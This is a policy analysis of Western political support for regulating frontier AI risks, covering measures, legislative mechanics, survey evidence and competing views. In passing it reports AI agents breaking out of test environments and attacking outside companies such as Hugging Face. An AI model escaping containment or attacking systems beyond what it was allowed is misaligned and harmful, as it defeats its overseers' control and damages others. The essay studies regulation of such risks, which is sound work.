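# How much Western governments support regulating the risks of advanced AI

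## What counts as political support for AI risk regulation

AI risk regulation means legally binding rules aimed at severe harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. These harms are loss of human control over an AI system, weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and major cyberattacks. Some proposals also address superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. Rules on deepfakes, copyright or the electricity use of data centres are also part of AI policy, but supporting them is poor evidence of support for AI risk regulation, because a politician can favour all of them without having a view on whether frontier AI is dangerous.

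As of early December 2026, the European Union and several American states have passed laws to regulate the risks of advanced AI. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has done so, though many members of both say they want to. Whether that counts as support depends on which politicians are considered, what measure they favour and how much they have risked for it. Stated support is what officials say in surveys, speeches, letters and signed statements, while enacted support is what governments do with legal effect, by voting, legislating, funding and enforcing.

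### Who "the government" is

The people in a government, including its head, ministry and agency officials, legislators and advisers, often disagree. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and his government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). On 30 November Burnham himself warned a committee of MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. He read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, whose officials believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace humans' ability to control them. He also admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to give AI a Cabinet minister, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

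Party membership is not a reliable indicator of support either. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Brussels the split was between institutions. Representatives of the national governments were reluctant from the outset to put obligations on frontier developers, while the strongest advocates of strict rules were in the European Parliament. This account comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks, up to June 2026, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

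A survey of legislative aides is therefore evidence about aides, and a president's speech is evidence about the president.

### The measures, from mild to severe

The measures differ in how much they limit a company's freedom to decide whether to build or release an AI system. Disclosure rules leave that decision to the company, but require it to publish a safety framework describing which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. They usually also require it to report serious incidents to the authorities. CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them included a published framework and most included incident reporting. California's law usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

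In an independent audit or test, an outsider checks the company's claims. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped draft the European Union's code of practice for these models, supports such checks because he thinks companies should not check their own work. Companies have resisted them. Legislators in New York and California each included a requirement for them in a bill but removed it before the governor signed. Illinois has since approved a bill that keeps the requirement.

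An emergency power to halt an AI system, often called a kill switch, can take two forms. One bill before Congress would make companies maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Another would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both. In June 2026 CSIS judged that the kill switch had lost traction, since none of the newer state bills it examined contained one, but by December the idea was back in several proposals in Washington and in California.

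Licensing requires a company to get official approval before it proceeds, whereas an emergency power only lets officials stop it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly argued for licences in 2023. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would require frontier companies to have a federal charter and to get federal approval for each advanced model before release, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

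The same bill contains the most severe measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Crowell & Moring list other criteria in the bill, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, so if a system could meet the definition solely by being able to accelerate AI research, the ban would reach much nearer to existing products than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

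Equally strict rules can also differ in how many companies they cover. The European Union's heaviest duties start at models trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's size and cost. California's law starts at ten times that figure and reserves its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI's records in May 2026 included three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. A politician who backs "disclosure" may therefore mean a rule for a handful of companies or for many more.

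Liability does not fit this ordering well, because courts impose it after the harm has happened. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants companies to pay for damage caused by their recklessly designed AI agents, but says he does not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He supports a binding rule that could apply to major cyberattacks, but he cannot be counted as accepting the broader argument about loss of control.

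### The evidence, by what it costs the politician

Answering a survey carries little political risk, particularly if the survey is anonymous. A signature or a speech publicly ties a politician to a view, and opponents can quote it later. Taking a public position may also benefit politicians. Potential candidates for the 2028 presidential election hurried out AI proposals in September 2026, when the subject was in the news.

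Sponsoring a bill takes staff time and ties the politician to a particular text, but it is a weak predictor of whether the bill will become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes many state AI bills, counted 1,134 state bills on all AI subjects in 2025, of which states enacted 131, fewer than one in eight (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politicians who talk about a bill don't always get as far as sponsoring one. In late September 2026, talks between Democratic and Republican senators on AI safety stalled, and it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

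A recorded vote is stronger evidence of support, but only for the measure being voted on. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote shows that senators did not want to block state AI laws, but not that 99 of them favour rules on frontier AI. Some may have been thinking of child safety or states' rights, and because the vote was so lopsided, no one had to stand out from their party.

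Enacted law commits a whole government, and passing it usually means overruling objections from industry, a rival ministry or the government's own side. Enforcement and budgets are the strongest evidence of support because they require a government to keep spending money and losing goodwill after the law is signed. They can also suggest a different level of support than a country's laws do. Britain has no frontier AI law, but its AI testing centre has roughly eight times the budget of its US counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

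This ordering is a rule of thumb, and the political damage from an act varies with the person. Fiefia defied a White House of his own party, which looks damaging, but four months later he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

### One politician on both scales

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has taken a position on nearly every measure short of a ban, but his commitment has varied widely.

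| Date | What Newsom did | Measure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Vetoed a bill with audits and a kill switch | Audits, emergency halt | Legal act, against |
| September 2025 | Signed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports | Disclosure | Enacted law |
| 2026 | Signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of auditors | Groundwork for audits | Enacted law |
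| 18 September 2026 | Ordered agencies and experts to work on stronger rules, including ways to shut models down | Emergency halt | Executive order for advice |
| 18 November 2026 | Published proposals for compulsory independent testing, state shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor | Audits, emergency halt, limits on development | Public statement |

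*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) compares the September order with the veto two years earlier. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises the November proposals, which are recommendations without legal force. Newsom has therefore enacted measures on disclosure and some steps toward audits, and he now says he supports powers that he once vetoed.

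In his veto message, Newsom objected that the 2024 bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public false confidence. But the law he signed a year later also covers only very large models, which suggests that he cared at least as much about how strict the duties were as about which models they covered. The November 2026 proposals would restore some of the 2024 bill's strictness. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so another governor will have to decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

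### Who can pass or block a law

In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text. The House of Representatives decides by simple majority. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority wants, which is called a filibuster. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and will need at least four Republicans to pass most legislation (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). A simple majority of senators could change the 60-vote rule, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Young (2026), in *Will Democrats Pull The Plug On The Filibuster?*,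 sees little practical gain for Democrats in abolishing the filibuster while President Trump can veto what they pass. Each state legislature can pass its own laws, subject to the governor's veto, unless a federal law overrides state law on the subject, which is called pre-emption.

Three institutions make European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the near-exclusive right to propose laws. The Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then agree on one text. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A few large states can therefore block a law that the Parliament wants. The Commission also enforces the rules on frontier models through its AI Office, so its support still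 matters after a law passes.

In Britain, the party with a majority in the House of Commons normally forms the government, which controls most of the Commons' time. Legislators who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but these get only a few days of debate a year and rarely become law without the government's help. The unelected House of Lords can amend and delay most bills but seldom stops one that the Commons insists on. A British prime minister with a secure majority can usually pass a law he wants, so his failure to introduce one is stronger evidence of his priorities than the same failure by an American president would be.

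### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, European negotiators added general-purpose models to their draft AI Act, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. By 2025 governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness. The Trump administration published a plan that opened with a call to remove "red tape", the hosts of the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its title, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. New York and California still passed frontier AI laws that year. Concern about safety grew again in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered making reviews of such models compulsory, but in June it settled on a voluntary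 review. That summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on the 30th Burnham gave his warning to MPs. Four days later, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several AI bills were circulating in Congress, with no consensus on which of their ideas should become law.

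## Four views of how much support there is

People have drawn four different conclusions from the same mixture of warnings, stalled bills and state laws. The broad-support view is that most politicians already favour binding rules and that support is still growing. The weak-commitment view is that many politicians favour rules but few will accept political damage to pass them. The growth-first view is that governments put economic growth and competition ahead of AI risk rules. The event-driven view is that support rises after AI incidents and may fade when attention moves on.

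### Campaigners who expect a breakthrough

Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, an American group that wants to halt all frontier AI development. In early December 2026 it launched a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. He told the Associated Press that even people in the "let it rip" camp, who want unrestricted development, now recognise that this is "not really a tenable position". He expects that position to "break dramatically" as voters press their representatives. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the same reporters that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public has become more engaged and new state laws put pressure on federal legislators. Such a deal could be far milder than the halt Aroneanu wants.

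In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, says an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster in the Senate. But he doubts that a useful bill could get enough votes to override a veto.

The most detailed case for broad support comes from Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI has been briefing parliamentarians individually. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory meetings she held between September 2024 and February 2026. She asked politicians to sign a statement that cites expert warnings of extinction and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. More than 100 parliamentarians from all the main parties signed, although staff and MPs had told her early on that nobody would put their name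 to the word "extinction". She noticed little difference between parties in how the meetings went, and she describes lack of awareness as the main obstacle. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues, so support spread faster with less effort.

The campaign had 125 signatories by early May 2026, according to lgonza's essay *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. About half of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. That is a high rate, but people who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, and the signatories made up only about 9 percent of all parliamentarians. The campaign passed 100 names by December 2025, after about a year, and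 added roughly 25 in the next five months, so the rate fell from about eight a month to about five. For Labour members, signing also meant supporting something their own manifesto had already promised, which made it easier than the statement's alarming wording suggests.

### Promises without a bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that "we remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* points out that another minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the sentence word for word a year later. Kyle had also warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But after a year in office the government had not even published a consultation, and City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to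 rescue UK's broken AI policy* called this "a year of drift".

The complaints continued in January 2026, when a Liberal Democrat peer asked in the House of Lords how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had produced neither the consultation nor a draft (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's planned bills, again contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). In September, lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal commentary site, saw no progress under Burnham either.

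These critics can accept that ministers were sincere. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a superintelligence ban blames the delay on "competing priorities". Research on salience, the weight people give an issue relative to others, suggests why ministers kept putting other issues ahead of AI. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but ranks the issue low when asked to compare it with others. A minister who delays an AI bill therefore disappoints many people slightly, but risks fewer votes than one who delays action on hospital waiting lists.

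Politicians may also have little to gain from raising the subject. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action, which the researchers think helps explain politicians' hesitation. These findings may not apply to messages about catastrophe.

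There have been signs of the same reluctance in Washington since the midterms. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdictions. A politician can oppose a new panel and still want strict rules, but these leaders were unwilling to share some authority, which is a small sacrifice compared with defying a president or a large donor.

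### Governments that put growth first, and why some think they are right

Critics and defenders of the Trump administration largely agree that it puts growth and competition ahead of AI risk rules. In Executive Order 14409, the administration rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some people see the same priorities in Europe and regret them. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, for example, describes a "troubling trend toward deregulation" in Britain and the European Union while the public wants more rules. Others defend these priorities for several reasons.

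One objection is that the dangers are speculative. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson instead offered to call members back for a vote if anyone had a workable answer, but thought Congress did not yet know enough about the possible rules to hurry. By then OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test and attacked real companies, so the objection is now weak against rules on cyberattacks. It is stronger against rules on permanent loss of human control, which remains a forecast.

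A second reason is that existing law is enough. Baroness Lloyd, a British minister, told the Lords that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. Under this approach, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees it in banks, with no separate regime for the companies that build the models. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that Britain's technology department has also insisted that AI is already regulated. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that people who misuse a tool should answer for the harm, as they do with firearms. Both arguments fit fraud or medical error better than the attacks of summer 2026, when the developer was still testing the system and no customer had misused it. A defender could reply that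 courts can still hold the developer liable. Lloyd's phrase "the vast majority" also leaves room for treating frontier models differently.

Trump's allies, including some venture capitalists, suspect that the largest AI companies want rules because rules would protect them from competitors. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic think development is moving too fast, they can slow down without asking Washington to force their competitors to do the same, according to Basu. But the companies say they want coordination because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, and Sacks's argument doesn't address this. The worry that rules would entrench large companies applies more to some measures than others. California's revenue threshold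 exempts newcomers from the main duties, whereas requiring a licence for every advanced model could favour companies that already have the staff to obtain one.

Reason also objects that rules would deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. It cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and has shortened early drug research, and quotes a policy analyst who thinks strict liability for developers would have discouraged the experiments that led to it. British politicians make a milder version of the argument. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer praised the AI Security Institute's testing but said the risks had to be balanced against AI's potential to be one of the biggest drivers of growth.

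Another objection to regulation is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September, and in November two senior House Republicans urged him to support low-cost American models because they saw China's growing dominance as a threat to US economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This objection is stronger the more a rule would slow American companies. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, while the pause in the Sanders bill would stop the training of covered models.

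A government that puts growth first can still impose binding measures on AI companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. The administration kept its general safety reviews voluntary. The growth-first view is easier to defend as a claim about such governments' priorities than as a claim that they will never restrict AI companies.

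### Those who credit the incidents of 2026

In his warning to MPs on 30 November, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he became prime minister in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He had doubted that AI needed a Cabinet minister but now said he was "extremely relieved" to have appointed one, the Press Association reported on Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site. Growing salience does not necessarily mean growing support for rules, because politicians can pay more attention to an issue and still disagree about what to do.

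Wiblin makes the stronger claim that incidents created support. He thinks two events did more than anything else to make Congress willing to act: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of the dangers. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto would take another demonstration at least as shocking. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* also connects the attacks with attention in Congress, and describes a letter in which Senator Hawley asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident. Public warnings can also sway individual politicians. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

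Support that rises this way may also fall. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a five-country survey in which public concern about loss of control dropped from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Leicht warns in *Seductive Salience* that "high-salience AI politics is high-volatility AI policy". He argues that once voters care about AI, they will blame it for unemployment and other troubles whatever the real cause, and that majorities for AI policy will then depend more on the state of the economy than on what AI systems can do.

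Incidents cannot explain all of the support, however. ControlAI collected its 125 signatures before the summer of 2026, and California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025.

### Which views can be true together

Most members of a legislature may favor binding rules even if few would risk anything to pass them. The broad-support and weak-commitment views therefore disagree mainly about what happens next. García Martínez expects growing awareness to lead to political action, while people who have waited since 2024 for the British bill have reason to doubt it. Legislators can also broadly support regulation while the president puts growth first, which is roughly how Wiblin describes Washington. Even Reason, which opposes most of the bills, says in its title that both parties want to regulate AI.

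The weak-commitment and growth-first views are harder to reconcile when they are about the same government. If ministers have decided that growth matters more, their failure to legislate is deliberate, and they are likely to resist further pressure. If they merely have other priorities, a modest push might be enough. Either view could explain the missing British bill. When a rule would require little of a government, one with weak commitment would let it pass, while one that objects to such rules would try to stop it. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill in Utah, which is hard to explain as weak commitment.

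Broad support and event-driven support can look identical just after an incident, but only broad support should still be there months later.

An earlier change of mind in Congress shows how hard it can be to tell these views apart. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. By 2024 he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down, and said he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". The same report, reproduced in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, says that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies and found more of his colleagues doubting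 that advanced models were dangerous. These shifts could reflect fading attention, weak commitment, successful lobbying or a reasonable demand for evidence. In June 2026 Obernolte introduced a bill that Crowell & Moring list among the proposals for compulsory rules on frontier developers, so his doubts, or his colleagues', did not last either.

### Where they disagree, and what each predicts

The disagreement is over four points. Few of the people quoted here have made forecasts precise enough to check, so most of these predictions are inferred from their arguments.

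| Disputed point | Broad support | Weak commitment | Growth first | Event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is officials' stated support sincere? | Yes. They give the same answers in private as in public, and more of them agree each year. | Mostly, but they rank AI below other issues. | Sometimes, but those who run governments choose growth when the two conflict. | Yes when they say it, but their answers depend on how recent the last incident was. |
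| Does it survive a vote or a cost? | Yes. Strict bills win votes from both parties. | Mild bills pass, while costly duties disappear from the text before the vote. | Leaders veto, block or delay bills unless they also help security or competition. | Only while an incident is fresh. |
| Do voters and incidents change behaviour? | They speed up a trend that already existed. | They produce speeches and hearings, and laws only if voters punish inaction. | Governments respond with voluntary agreements and narrow security measures. | They are the main cause of action, and support falls in quiet periods. |
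| Can industry and rivalry with China block rules? | They can delay or weaken rules, but not for long. | Yes, easily, because few politicians will fight back. | Yes, and rivalry with China matters most because leaders share the concern. | Yes in quiet periods, but much less after a shock. |

If politicians expressed less support anonymously than in public, that would suggest some of their public support is insincere and count against the broad-support view. If their answers matched, the weak-commitment view could still be right, because a politician can sincerely favour a rule and still do nothing about it, as Kyle may have done.

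A vote helps distinguish between the views only if the bill contains something that companies or the executive strongly oppose. Nearly all the views imply that disclosure rules will pass. Compulsory audits are a better test, and they survived in Illinois but not in New York or California.

The midterms provided some evidence for each side on voters and incidents. Crowell & Moring report that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters rank AI low. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the anger at data centres to electricity bills and noise. A politician could respond to those voters without regulating frontier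 AI. A long period without a serious incident would be more informative, because only the event-driven view clearly predicts that support would then collapse.

Bills that restrict American companies without also hurting Chinese ones reveal the most about how industry and China affect support. Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70 or more Senate votes. He is surest about tighter controls on chip exports to China and rules to stop China from stealing American models, but politicians who put growth first could vote for both. He is less certain about compulsory incident reports and kill switches. These would bind American companies whatever China does, so large majorities for them would be much better evidence of broad support for AI risk regulation.

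## What lawmakers and their staff say in surveys

In surveys, most of the American congressional aides, state legislators and local officials who responded favoured regulating AI in some form. But few senior congressional staff expected Congress to pass a law. The questions barely covered severe harms such as loss of control over AI.

### Aides who want the government to regulate

The highest figure comes from a poll of congressional aides, in which 86 percent of respondents said the government should be the first stop for regulating AI. The share was 96 percent among aides to Democrats and 77 percent among aides to Republicans. The poll was run under the name Capitol Pulse by CNCT, a social network app that The New Republic described at its launch as exclusively for people who work on Capitol Hill. HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional aides, reported the results in *Congressional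 Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*.

HillFaith doesn't give the exact question, but aides apparently had only two answers to choose from, since the remaining 4 percent of Democratic aides and 23 percent of Republican aides all chose private industry. Aides who wanted no new rules apparently had no way to say so. The 86 percent total is also questionable. HillFaith averaged the two parties' figures, which is correct only if equal numbers of Democratic and Republican aides answered. It also reports 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger ones, and the total can't be lower than both unless some respondents didn't give their age.

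Another CNCT poll asked congressional aides which level of government should regulate AI. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported on 3 February that 57 percent chose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, with almost identical support in both parties. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 37 percent wanted only federal rules, 3 percent only state rules and 3 percent presidential executive orders. These figures add up to 100, so this poll also has no recorded answer for people who wanted no regulation. If aides saw the phrase "reasonable combination" in the poll, the wording probably attracted some of them. The result is evidence against support for pre-emption, but an aide could choose any of the four answers without wanting strict rules.

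HillFaith gives no sample size for either poll. HillFaith's *Most of Surveyed Aides Say Religion Plays Positive Role in American Life* says CNCT puts its weekly question to "hundreds" of the roughly 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill, but the number who answered could be much smaller.

Aides' support for government involvement also has limits. In another CNCT poll, 63 percent of aides opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies, and 67 percent of Democratic aides were strongly opposed, according to HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*.

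### Senior staff who expect no law

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, runs an anonymous survey of senior congressional staff called the Canvass with LSG, a public affairs firm. In 2023, 63 percent of respondents said it was important to the member they worked for that Congress prioritise legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI development, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. The figure was 55 percent among Republican staff and 71 percent among Democratic staff. Another 14 percent of all respondents said it was unimportant, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. In the same survey, only 13 percent thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

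Expectations were no higher three years later. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 11 percent of respondents thought a "federal AI framework" was likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, including 5 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans. In a companion survey of 173 lobbyists, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street*, 21 percent thought Congress was likely to pass AI standards.

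The change from 13 to 11 percent doesn't mean that staff became more pessimistic, because LSG used different wording each time and the samples are small. In November 2025, 85 people answered, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). If a similar number took part the following April, 11 percent was about nine people.

### Why wanting and expecting differ

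Some of the gap between CNCT's 86 percent and the Canvass's 11 percent comes from surveying different people. HillFaith puts the average age of congressional aides at 27, whereas nearly half of the senior staff in the November 2025 Canvass had worked in Congress for more than ten years. But the 2023 Canvass asked senior staff both kinds of question, and the gap was still 50 points.

In one answer, those staff described what their own member wanted, and in the other they predicted what Congress as a whole would do. A member can want a law while his staff correctly expect that the House, the Senate and the president won't agree on one. Members who all want "something on AI" may want different things. In September 2026 Speaker Johnson said the frontier companies could slow down without the government telling them to, and he ruled out a moratorium because of China. The House Democratic leader,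 Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), which quotes both, reports that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in a comprehensive proposal by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Republicans could not agree among themselves, and Democrats seemed ready to wait for the midterms. The midterms are now over, so the April forecast is a poor guide to what the new Congress will do.

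The wording of the April question may also have lowered the figure, particularly among Democrats. In March 2026 Trump had asked Congress for a framework that would override state AI laws, and on 13 April Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) said Congress was unlikely to pass it. Staff answered the Canvass between 6 and 24 April, so many of them probably took "federal AI framework" to mean Trump's plan. A Democratic aide who wanted strict rules could have expected that plan to fail and been glad. In 2023, when LSG asked only about "AI regulation", Democrats had been slightly more optimistic than Republicans. But Republican staff in April 2026 were more optimistic about most of the bills on the list, perhaps because their party controlled Congress.

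General gloom about Congress explains less than one might think. In late 2023, 81 percent of senior staff told the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, that it was not "functioning as a democratic legislature should". The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reported the result. Yet in April 2026 staff expected Congress to pass plenty of other things:

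| Legislation | Staff who thought it likely to pass |
|---|---|
| Reopening the Department of Homeland Security | 95% |
| Renewing a foreign surveillance law | 94% |
| A second budget reconciliation bill | 76% |
| Easing housing construction | 60% |
| Protecting children online | 43% |
| A federal AI framework | 11% |

The first four figures are from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). If Congress did not act on the top two bills, a department would stay closed or surveillance powers would lapse, whereas no programme would shut down if Congress left AI for another year. The third, a reconciliation bill, can pass the Senate without the 60 votes that an AI law would normally need.

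Senior staff are well placed to judge what Congress will do, but they are not always right. Most of them correctly predicted a government shutdown in 2025, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025). In November of that year, 90 percent expected Republicans to keep the Senate in 2026, but Democrats won it. Their pessimism on AI has so far been justified.

The 50-point gap fits the weak-commitment view, but it could also arise if most members were fully committed and a few leaders or a hostile president stood in their way. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask what members would give up for an AI law, or how AI ranks against other issues. Staff can call any number of issues important to their boss, so the 63 percent figure is weak evidence that AI is a priority for members.

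### State legislators who agree until the rules get specific

The most detailed survey of what kind of regulation legislators want is almost five years old. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

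Nearly all respondents (96 percent) supported managing AI carefully, which is hard to oppose. 65 percent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Fewer (45 percent) would back a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, though this was still the second most popular kind of legislation, after privacy.

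The parties disagreed about how binding the rules should be. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans (53 percent) preferred less formal oversight, and 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so each of these figures could be off by 10 points or more. Even so, the 29-point difference between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance.

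Jacobson and her colleagues also examined how legislators voted on actual bills. In 2019, Illinois passed a bill with support from both parties that required employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it contained no enforcement provisions. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. The researchers suggest that early agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down once legislators consider stricter ones.

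This fits the weak-commitment view, though the disputes were mainly about racial discrimination, which already divided the parties. The parties have no such history of division over loss of control or cyberattacks. The researchers think legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that looks new than on one already associated with a party. Legislators might therefore agree on strict rules for frontier AI more easily than they did on rules for hiring or insurance.

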